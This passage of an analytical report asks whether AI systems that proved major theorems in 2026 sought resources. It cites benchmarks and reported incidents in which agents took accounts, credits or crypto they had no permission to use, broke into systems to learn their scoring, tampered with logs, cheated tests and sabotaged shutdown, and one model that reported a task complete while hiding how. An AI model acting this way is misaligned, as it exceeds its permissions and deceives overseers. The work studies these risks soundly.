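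Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the library's five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. Those theorems include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, whereas the communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis.

The theorem could be false only if several errors coincided, which is very unlikely. But the certificate covers only the finished file, so it doesn't show how Claude behaved or what computing it used.

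### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge wrote that posting a written version would be inappropriate because it would be unreadable "slop". He added in a footnote, "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026)). Newspapers repeated the number. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

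Several mathematicians objected to how he released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish an argument that its author did not fully understand. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers was milder. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that reading a paper line by line leads to understanding why a theorem is true, whereas a computer check gives him confidence but not that understanding.

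The original library was far longer than necessary. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and the rest builds mathematical tools, many of which Mathlib lacked. When they deleted code that nothing else used, they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation under human direction. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it and packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. He said he could not reveal much more about the method.

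Sernau's team stressed that no mathematician had read the new version from start to finish. Rubinstein ran several checkers on it and reported on 26 November that they had found no errors. The second draft of his own exposition, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, was 265 pages long and still incomplete. AI wrote much of two other expositions, which are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long, and nobody has fully reviewed either. International Business Times reported in December that no journal had published a complete readable account.

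### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft on the same problem by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo was aiming at the Hecke L-functions, a larger family than Alpöge's that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft for months, and the two had planned about another year of work. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad feared that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity now required AI.

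The draft is unfinished. Masullo said it was in no state for submission, and on page 522 he had left a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad considered the approach credible and without major gaps, and described it as completely different from Alpöge's.

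Masullo had avoided AI partly because he did not trust the companies' systems with his ideas. Conrad explained that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. After the dispute over Navier–Stokes, the worry was reasonable, whether or not any model would have used his work.

### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the $1 million. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

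### Computing and conduct in November

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published how much computing the proof took. Alpöge did not identify the version of Claude in his note, as IBTimes Australia observed in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though later reports describe it as an internal version. Anthropic declined to comment and did not make Alpöge available for interviews.

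If a line of Lean averages 10 to 20 tokens, the library's published files contain roughly 170 to 350 million tokens, or 6 to 11 times everything Claude wrote in August. Claude probably generated many more tokens than that, counting its reasoning and failed attempts, though it could have generated fewer if simple scripts produced some of the files. The project also needed a good deal of ordinary computing, since compiling the whole library took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

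The length of the library is a poor guide to how much computing the theorem requires. One outsider claimed to have shortened about 70% of the proof to 35,000 lines with a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription. He avoided subagents because they would have used up his weekly allowance. Nobody has confirmed his claim, and rewriting a known proof is much easier than finding one.

It is unknown whether Claude had an opportunity to take resources. It almost certainly had some way to run code, since it produced so much working Lean, but no public account describes its tools, network access or monitoring. More computing would probably have helped at some point in the six weeks, if only by letting Claude test more ideas at once.

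Claude also had an easier way to get more computing. It could have asked Alpöge, who worked for the company that ran the model and badly wanted a proof. Nobody has reported whether it did. A system disposed to gain resources dishonestly might have exaggerated its progress to him, and a search for suspicious commands would miss that. The Lean check confirmed the final claim, but not the accuracy of every progress report along the way. There is no sign that Claude misled Alpöge, but his own account could not rule it out, since he did not fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

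Outsiders would also have been less likely than in August to hear of a problem, because Anthropic has released no comparable transcripts. Commercial considerations affected the timing of even good news. On 15 November, Alpöge asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce the proof. He published it five days later, the day after the company's shares began trading, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". A company about to list its shares would have had even more reason to delay reporting a breach.

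With guesses of 0.5 for opportunity, 0.6 for benefit, 0.7 for ability and 0.3 for detection and disclosure, *q* is about 0.06. The lack of any report then lowers the probability that Claude was disposed to take resources from 50% to about 48%. This is the same change as in August, although this time Claude completed the task.

The release of the proof also created an opportunity to run code on other people's computers, because Lean files can run programs while they are being compiled. Dozens of people compiled the library within a day, before anyone could have read it. Because of the risk of malicious code, the communities ran their checkers on an export of the proof that cannot execute anything. This protected their verdict, but not the computers on which people had compiled the original files. Nobody has reported finding malicious code. Volunteers could compile future libraries of this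 kind on a machine with no network connection and log any attempt to open one.

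## Resource-seeking by language models outside mathematics

Some researchers, unlike the developers behind the mathematics runs, have set out to test whether language models take resources without permission. The models seldom did this when allowed to act in realistic settings. In one study, they did it most often when they could not finish the task honestly. In 2026, AI developers also reported models that exceeded their permitted limits, mostly to get something a task required.

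### Asking models what they would do

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model under test writes a reply, and another model judges whether it shows the behaviour. No category covers acquiring computing power or money, though hacking and self-copying come close.

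Two models usually differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by running the benchmark on 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker, a method developers commonly use for mathematics and coding.

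Before that stage began, the judge flagged 29 of the 76 replies, up from 19 at an earlier stage of training. The count peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning and fell to 9 in the finished model. For a larger model from the same family, the count fell from 27 to 17, but the researchers tested only two versions of it.

The fall is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always encourage such behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker that rewards only correct answers gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or deceive. Many language models for mathematics have been trained in a similar way.

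The scores are not very reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of replies on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Two judges who each flagged 46% of replies at random would agree about half the time, so the peak may partly be noise. The researchers also capped reply length at 1,024, presumably in tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached the cap before they got to a plan, which would lower their scores.

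Some scenarios strongly encourage the behaviour. In one, the model runs a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". In another, it is a team manager whose boss may replace it if a project runs late. A model that responds by writing about scheming may only be playing its assigned role.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change the rate. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to the same scenarios. One told the model to complete its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and self-copying, among other things. For the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B, the rate was 81.69% with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. These percentages match 58 and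 2 replies out of 71, although the benchmark has 76 scenarios.

Hoscilowicz reports no rate for prompts without either ending, so we can't tell what the model would have done without them. The high rate also partly reflects obedience, since the prompt instructed the model to keep control of resources. A version of Qwen3-30B without instruction training responded less to the endings, with rates of 60% and 25%.

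A system whose only goal is to prove a theorem should not give up useful resources because of one extra sentence in its prompt, so these models don't look like the machine in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe. But this sensitivity to wording also means that a model that didn't seek resources in a mathematics run might do so under a different prompt. Sumner told Claude to "believe in yourself", and nobody knows how it would have responded to an instruction to prove the hypothesis by any means.

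### Letting models act

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested models' actions rather than their responses to stories. It gave seven models control of a Linux machine in a closed environment and lists of ten maintenance tasks to work through. Each model did 40 runs, for 2,800 tasks in all. A judge model checked for power-seeking, such as taking unneeded resources or evading oversight.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. Before this correction, the average rate of resource acquisition was only 0.87%. The highest corrected rate for any form of power-seeking was about 5.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers attribute part of this to hallucination. The model often started the next task on the list before anyone had assigned it.

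Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control, as Kaur recommends. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge could therefore recognise blatant cases, but a model that hides its conduct would be harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, and people checked only a sample of the tasks it had judged harmless.

Misconduct was more common on longer tasks. The rate of power-seeking was 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20, though hallucination may explain some of the difference. No task could last more than 25 turns, whereas in August Claude's subagents ran 2,400 commands while working on the Riemann hypothesis.

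The two GPT-5 models cheated on the tasks' automatic tests more often than they sought power, at a rate of 8 to 9%. Grok 4 Fast almost never cheated, because it usually gave up on a difficult task after four or five turns. It also completed fewer tasks than most of the other models. The researchers concluded that cheating requires the ability to find a shortcut, pressure to succeed and enough persistence to reach the point where the shortcut is useful.

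#### When the honest route is closed

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report the test closest to the mathematical cases. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to submit a training job to a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline, and can use an account that nobody assigned to it and that has a larger quota. In another, it can cover a shortfall in its cloud budget by moving credits from a different team.

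A program scored each run by checking the files and accounts afterwards, so the score did not depend on a model's judgment of the transcript. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The budget task and two others accounted for 73 of these. The GPU task and the remaining three accounted for only 13, in 960 runs.

The researchers varied one condition at a time:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
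|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Models took shortcuts mainly when the shortcuts helped, as the benefit condition assumes. Telling a model that its task was critical made no difference, but making honest success impossible raised the rate of shortcuts from about 2% to 18%. The last two rows show that usefulness mattered even when no rule prohibited the behavior, though neither row involves taking anything without permission.

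The models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none in 168 runs each. When GPT-5.5 could not cover the budget shortfall honestly, it reported the remaining amount and left the task unfinished. But each model faced a blocked route only 21 times, so zero cases in those runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

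In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave the models an approved way to report the obstacle. A reminder of the policy had the same effect. In at least some runs, the models therefore seem to have taken the shortcut because they had no obvious way to ask.

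These rates roughly show what a search of the mathematical records could establish. GPT-6 Astra made 68 attempts on Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures and ran out of money on 65 of them, a situation somewhat like a blocked route. If it tried to exceed its budget at the blocked-route rate of 18%, the chance that it would never do so in 68 attempts would be about two in a million. At the ordinary rate of 2%, the chance would be about 27%. If the attempts were independent, a thorough search that found nothing could therefore rule out the higher rate but not the lower one.

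Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a study by Hopman and colleagues (2026) that included resource acquisition. The study found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, but the rates were highly sensitive to prompts that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

### Events in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture acted outside its permitted environment on other tasks, whereas earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI security test, apparently to learn how the test scored them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* attributes this finding about their motive to METR, which evaluates AI models and sent investigators to OpenAI.

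Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that in June another OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. The tokens had no value outside testing, and the model needed them to pay a fee.

All three events count as resource-seeking, because the models went after access or funds that nobody had given them. But in each case they sought something that served the task or the score. Nobody has reported that these models tried to stockpile money or computing power, though the Hugging Face break-in may also have given the agents use of other people's computers.

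The one documented exception is ROME, an agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME used GPUs provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been prompted to do so. Mining turns computing power into money and has no natural stopping point, so this is the event that most resembles the thought experiment.

Yet the ROME case fits Bostrom's thesis poorly. He argues that agents acquire resources as a means to their goals, but nobody has identified a goal that the mining served. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains that ROME did not need to mine anything to complete its assigned task. Reinforcement learning may have accidentally strengthened a useless pattern of commands, or the model may have had some further use for the money. The developers call the events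 "instrumental side effects", which does not settle which explanation is right, and the evidence comes from their own account.

OpenAI also describes a minor case involving computing. After a resource its model had been using disappeared, the model explored the same user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. This may have been a clumsy search for the missing resource.

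#### How long discovery took

Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that the model spent the test tokens on 26 June and that OpenAI found out 91 days later, on 25 September. The model had reported its task as complete without mentioning whose tokens it had used. In ROME's case, the alert came from a firewall on the cloud service.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after the agents found it, and Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis five days after the breakthrough. If misconduct can take three months to discover, a lack of reports at the time of publication is weak evidence that none occurred. The null results from the autumn of 2026 may still change as companies review old records.

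Those records may not be reliable either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents in the security test tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A search of the records from the Erdős or Navier–Stokes runs would therefore be convincing only if the agents could not have altered them.

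### How the settings differed

The unit distance model offers the most useful comparison because it produced a celebrated proof with no reported misconduct and then broke rules elsewhere. Its general abilities can't explain the difference in its behavior. The tasks, the tools or the thoroughness of the monitoring must have differed, or chance played a part.

| Setting | Network access | Training for long tasks | Shortcut to success |
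|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | None | No | None that Lean would accept |
| Astra, Erdős conjectures | None | Not stated | None that the checker would accept |
| Claude, Riemann hypothesis, August | Yes | Not stated | None known |
| Unit distance model, other tasks | Restricted | Yes | Other systems' solutions, in one case |
| OpenAI's security test | Restricted | Not stated | Deceiving the scorer |
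| Test cryptocurrency | Yes | Not stated | Someone else's tokens |
| ROME | Yes, in practice | Yes | None: mining did not help |

The last column separates the mathematics runs from most of the incidents. In one of OpenAI's cases, the unit distance model looked for private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. Those solutions existed, and obtaining one would have been enough to succeed. An open conjecture usually has no existing solution for a model to find, and getting an invalid proof past Lean is much harder than exploiting an ordinary scoring program. A system working on such a problem would benefit mainly from more computing, which raises its chance of success only a little.

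This protection is incomplete. The answers to FrontierMath problems exist on several computers, and a rival's unpublished draft can contain the idea needed for a proof. Masullo kept his work on the Riemann hypothesis away from AI because he feared something similar. If a model had been able to reach his draft, that file might have helped it more than thousands of processors.

The type of task also matters. In a security test, agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an agent that attacks another company's systems is extending its assigned work to a target that nobody approved. Asking a model for a proof does not direct it towards other people's machines.

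Network access alone does not explain the differences between settings. Claude had an internet connection in August, and nobody has reported that it misused the connection. In three of the other settings in the table, models acted outside environments that were supposed to confine them. A formal restriction therefore doesn't eliminate opportunity for a persistent model, and the low values for opportunity in the sealed mathematics runs depend on how well the confinement worked.

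### Whether the events support claim C

The contrast between OpenAI's long-horizon model and its predecessors is the best evidence so far for claim C, that training for success on long tasks tends to produce resource-seeking. Cotra predicted that such training would strengthen habits like working around obstacles, and OpenAI reports that the new model often kept trying where earlier ones gave up. The higher rates on long tasks in *SysAdmin* also support the claim.

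Other explanations fit some of the evidence equally well. In one of OpenAI's examples, the company told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, while the benchmark's rules called for participants to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's rules. Conflicting instructions can explain why it tried to publish, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction instead of reporting the conflict.

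A model may also break a rule because it has forgotten it, without any disposition to seek resources. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model within its limits for longer. But forgetting can't explain the case of the private solutions, because the model's reasoning included a statement that it was working around a control.

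Researchers have previously mistaken models' confusion for self-interest. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple mathematics problems. In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

Long runs also give a model more chances to misbehave, even if its disposition has not changed. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of trying to get around a restriction. It would try at least once in about 2% of runs with 20 steps, and in about 86% of runs with 2,000 steps. An older model that stops after 20 steps would look much safer, although both models are equally likely to try at any given step. Greater skill has a similar effect, since OpenAI says that earlier models failed to find weaknesses in their environment.

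Another explanation is that training taught the models to seek high scores, and that they sought access only where it led to one. This fits the security test and the cheating in *SysAdmin*, but it does not explain ROME. It predicts good behaviour on mathematics when the only way to score is to produce a valid proof, and people have reported good behaviour there.

The evidence supports a narrower version of claim C. Training for persistence seems to make models more likely to take the specific thing they need to finish a task. There is little evidence that it makes them seek computing power or money more generally, and the results from OLMo suggest that some reinforcement learning may reduce resource-seeking. The narrower version is still a concern for mathematics, because a persistent model that came to see its token limit as the obstacle could take more computing power.

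The causes remain unsettled. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has called on companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the "motives" behind them. Developers could test claim C more directly by training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one in environments where taking extra resources sometimes helps and the other where it never does, and then giving both a hard theorem, too small a budget and a way to exceed it.

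## How the cases compare and how they have been read

The table below compares the six mathematics cases. Its entries for the four conditions are judgements based on what developers and testers have disclosed. The Erdős row covers only GPT-6 Astra's benchmark runs, because OpenAI has disclosed too little about the run that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

| Case | Opportunity | Benefit | Ability | Detection | Allotted budget | Human steering | Who reported it |
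|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Almost none | Some, on the slow problems | None | Likely for any large use | Up to three days a problem | People translated the problems | Google DeepMind |
| Olympiad models, 2025 | Almost none | Uncertain, on Problem 6 | None | Staff followed OpenAI's run | Nine hours, computing undisclosed | General hints for Gemini | Google and OpenAI |
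| FrontierMath, 2024–2026 | Little in Epoch AI's runs, more in Google's | In roughly one attempt in eight | Unknown | No reported search of the logs | 1 million tokens, or 48 hours for Google's system | None reported | Mostly Epoch AI |
| Erdős conjectures, September 2026 | Almost none | High | Unknown | No reported search of the logs | Nominally $300 a conjecture | None during an attempt | Epoch AI |
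| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Some, extent undisclosed | Probable | High | OpenAI's own monitoring | Grew to about 10,000 agents | Heavy | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis, August and November 2026 | Internet access in August, unknown in November | Small in August, probable in November | Moderate | Published transcripts in August only | No stated limit in August, undisclosed in November | Encouragement in August, a mathematician's direction in November | Anthropic and Alpöge |

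No case is high on all four conditions. Astra would have benefited most from extra resources but had no network access. Claude had an internet connection in August, but little use for more computing power. Nobody has described a run in which a system clearly lacked a resource and could reach it while an independent observer watched.

### Outsiders check the theorem and not the run

In 2024 the systems could act only on a proof. By 2026 Claude could run commands on a connected computer, and OpenAI's agents could run code and send one another messages. Systems gained these abilities mainly in the developers' own projects. In Epoch AI's container, Astra had about as little opportunity to seek resources in September 2026 as AlphaProof had two years earlier. Only developers have therefore observed the tests in which a system could do most, since independent testers have mostly run the most restricted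 ones. The transcripts Anthropic published in August are a partial exception.

By contrast, outside checking of the mathematics has become very good. Hindustan Times reported that Lean's developers had "full confidence" in the Riemann proof within a day. Outsiders can also quickly expose a misleading claim about a theorem. According to Marcus in *Erdosgate*, when OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck seemed to claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, critics objected within hours and he deleted the post the next day. Those critics could look up the old papers, but outsiders have no such public record of how a model behaved. OpenAI itself took 91 days to discover that one of its models had spent someone else's test cryptocurrency.

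### The case that the prediction failed

Some people drew a reassuring conclusion from language models well before the Riemann proof. Soares (2023) wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in response to people who said that such models had turned out "not very want-y" and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is the fullest statement since the proof. Snider accepts that a model able to do such mathematics will soon be able to do AI research, but denies that this should make anyone more pessimistic about human survival. He calls it a "lucky ordering for safety" that superhuman research arrived before "broad real-world autonomy", since the companies were training for both. He adds that there was no "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when a system's abilities extend to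 new areas but its good behaviour does not.

Snider writes that Claude could instead have told Alpöge that the hypothesis was too hard for it, or talked him into an easier problem, and doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. Snider adds that Claude could also have broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, but expects that the security measures added after the Hugging Face incident would have stopped the break-in. No such break-in made the news.

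His argument is strongest against the broadest statements of the thesis. *Instrumental convergence and human extinction* claims that "any advanced AI system would tend to pursue these instrumental goals" unless somebody explicitly programs it otherwise, and gives the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe as an example. A system then helped to prove that theorem, and the described behaviour did not follow. A defender could answer that Anthropic's training counts as programming it otherwise, but then ordinary training would have been enough to prevent the catastrophe, at least this time, and the thought experiment would be much less threatening.

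Snider's best point is about holding back, because the usual problem of detection does not weaken it. Claude could not have produced the proof if it had held back to the end. However, holding back is a different failing from taking too much, and only a success can rule it out. After OpenAI announced its August results, Noam Brown said that the company "did try other major problems without success", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. These apparently included Millennium problems. Astra may have lacked the ability to solve them, or it may have held back. It also had the most reason to seek more resources in those runs, and the public knows almost nothing about them.

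The absence of news reports is much weaker evidence. Earlier sections roughly estimated *q*, the chance that the public would have learned of an acquisition by a system disposed to take resources, at 0.067 for Navier–Stokes, 0.072 for Claude in August and 0.063 for Claude in November. If all these systems shared a single disposition and the three projects were independent tests of it, the absence of any report would multiply the odds of that disposition by 0.933 × 0.928 × 0.937, or about 0.81. That would lower a 50% probability to about 45%. Both assumptions are generous, because the systems came from two companies and may not share a disposition, and two of the three projects used versions of Claude and may not be independent tests.

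Snider also describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. The longest unsupervised stretch in the public accounts is the day and a half in August. In November Alpöge chose the direction and worked with Claude throughout. As for stealing somebody else's solution, Masullo did have an unfinished draft, which his former supervisor at Stanford had been reading for months. But there is no sign that Claude had any information about the draft, so nobody can say that it chose not to steal it.

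One commenter asked Snider how research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of a robot body. An agent that runs 2,400 shell commands and downloads 54 papers is already acting in the world. This may help Snider's case, because Claude's restraint is stronger evidence if it could act more freely, provided that somebody has looked at the records.

Hardly anyone held the most literal version of the prediction, the one on LessWrong, that every machine able to prove the theorem would turn the solar system into computronium. The proof shows that this version was wrong, since a machine proved the theorem and did not do this, which is clear even without access to Anthropic's logs.

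### The case that the prediction never applied

A second response is that the thesis was about a different kind of machine. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, as it stood in 2020, limits it to agents whose "ultimate goals are themselves unbounded", and the computer in its Riemann example has the theorem as its "sole, unconstrained goal". *Instrumental convergence and human extinction* cites the Wikipedia article as its source but applies the thesis to any advanced system. The popular version may have arisen through retellings like this one that omit the condition.

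None of the six cases contradicts the thesis once the condition is restored. AlphaProof had no way to represent processors, so it could not have sought them. Claude stopped after 650 ideas in August, which an unbounded maximiser would not have done.

This reply keeps claim B, that an unbounded maximiser with the means would seek resources, but gives up claim A, that capability alone brings resource-seeking. Giving up A is consistent with Bostrom's view, since he has always held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But without A, a system's mathematical ability is not by itself a reason to fear that it will seize computers. Anyone who fears this also needs to argue that the system resembles the machine in the story.

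Anyone who makes this reply also needs a way to recognise an unbounded maximiser that does not depend on what resources it takes. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the lack of resource-seeking is used to prove that the system was not a maximiser, and that conclusion is then used to explain the lack of resource-seeking. Claude's early stop is such independent evidence. There is nothing similar for the Navier–Stokes agents, because OpenAI has not said whether any of them gave up with compute left. Astra's habit of using its whole budget is compatible with its being a maximiser or not.

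The reply also cannot rest on a proof being a finite task, because Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips shows that a finite goal does not by itself keep a system from seeking resources. If Claude and Astra fall outside the thesis, it must be because they give weight to other things or have learned to stop. Developers instil both traits through training, which they change with every model, so a new model is exempt from the prediction only if its training still produces these traits.

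Critics can fairly complain that a warning about machines nobody builds is of little use. The best answer is that developers might build such a machine by accident, since customers will pay for a system that does not give up. That is claim C, about training for success on long tasks, and it needs its own evidence.

### The case that the danger stands

Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said it had been named as such over three decades. He argued that the methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon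 reach that level.

In the old thought experiment, the attempt to prove the theorem causes the disaster, whereas Yudkowsky, in his 2026 warning, treats the proof as a measure of how far AI has come. He does not claim that the run should have gone wrong, so the absence of resource-seeking in November does not contradict him. Snider agrees with him about the pace of progress but disagrees about what a more capable Claude would do.

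Andrew Sutherland, who ran several checkers on the Riemann proof in November, had named the same threshold in 2024. He said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". The mathematician Olle Häggström reports the remark in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), where he argues that ability in mathematics has much in common with ability in AI research. He fears that AI systems could begin to improve themselves within months.

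Häggström also considers the suggestion that the theorem was proved early because it was easier than people had thought. Soares conceded that it might have been, but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than people think.

Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, holds a similar view. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he considers AI research less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. He says AI still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

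If he is right, a system doing AI research would have more reason to seek resources than one doing mathematics. Experiments on AI models use large amounts of computing, and without it a researcher cannot find out whether an idea works. In most of the mathematics cases, a new idea helped more than extra processors would have. Good conduct in those cases is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave when extra computing would help a great deal.

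#### Whether survival should reassure anyone

Mowshowitz titled one section of his essay on the proof "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a system that wanted to take over the world would try only if it could succeed, and that there is a 1% chance that today's systems could. People would then survive the year 99% of the time even if the system wanted to take over. If the probability that it wants to was 50% at the start of the year, their survival lowers it only to 49.7%.

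Survival can be evidence, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Someone who drinks from a bottle labelled as poison and feels well the next morning has reason to doubt the label. Humanity's survival is weak evidence here because a system disposed to seek resources would probably have been unable to act on that disposition, or would have waited.

#### Soares on wanting

Yudkowsky's warning is about what AI systems can do. Soares gave a reason to expect their goals to change too. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals.

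Soares argues that something always goes wrong on a long task in a complicated world, so a system can finish only if it keeps returning to its target after setbacks. He concludes that ability on long tasks and wanting, in his sense, are nearly the same thing, and that it would be close to a contradiction for an AI to gain the ability without the wanting.

He adds that an AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and admiring friends. The invention of birth control made this difference clear. An AI trained on long tasks might likewise pursue goals that only correlated with success in training. It would also be very good at removing obstacles, and anyone who tried to shut it down would be an obstacle.

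Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he too expected more powerful systems to want things in this sense, but said Soares overstated the connection with ability on long tasks. A later review of the post pointed out that someone pleased that language models lack long-term goals and an investor disappointed that they can't run a company are reacting to the same fact. The reviewer also listed three ways a capable system could still be safe. It might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its task. Its wants might be built so that treachery is never attractive. Or people might stay involved and avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals alone.

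How strongly the mathematics results bear on Soares's claim depends on how much of the persistence came from people. Sumner told Claude to keep going, OpenAI's staff moved agents to the most promising problem, and Alpöge chose the setting in which Claude made its contributions. In all three projects, people helped with what Soares describes as returning to the target. He could therefore argue that the wanting came partly from them, and that the absence of resource-seeking in a system people steered is not evidence against his claim.

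Defenders of the reviewer's third way out can cite the same facts. People stayed involved in the two most celebrated results, and their involvement did not prevent success and may have helped.

The runs with the least human steering are a better test of Soares's claim. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture produced the mathematics without human guidance, and Astra worked alone for 15 and 16 hours on the two Erdős conjectures it resolved in the benchmark run. Both systems wanted a proof in Soares's sense. A commenter in the same discussion had already argued that language models want things when they are suitably prompted and run as agents, and that wanting is a matter of degree. That seems right, but it makes Soares's claim less alarming, because a system can want a proof very much while it works on one and want nothing afterwards.

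### The case that mathematics is special

In his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that the intelligence behind the proof "doesn't generalize very far beyond abstract domains like math and coding". If so, the proof may reveal little about AI in general, and a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Lee also observes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, and that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

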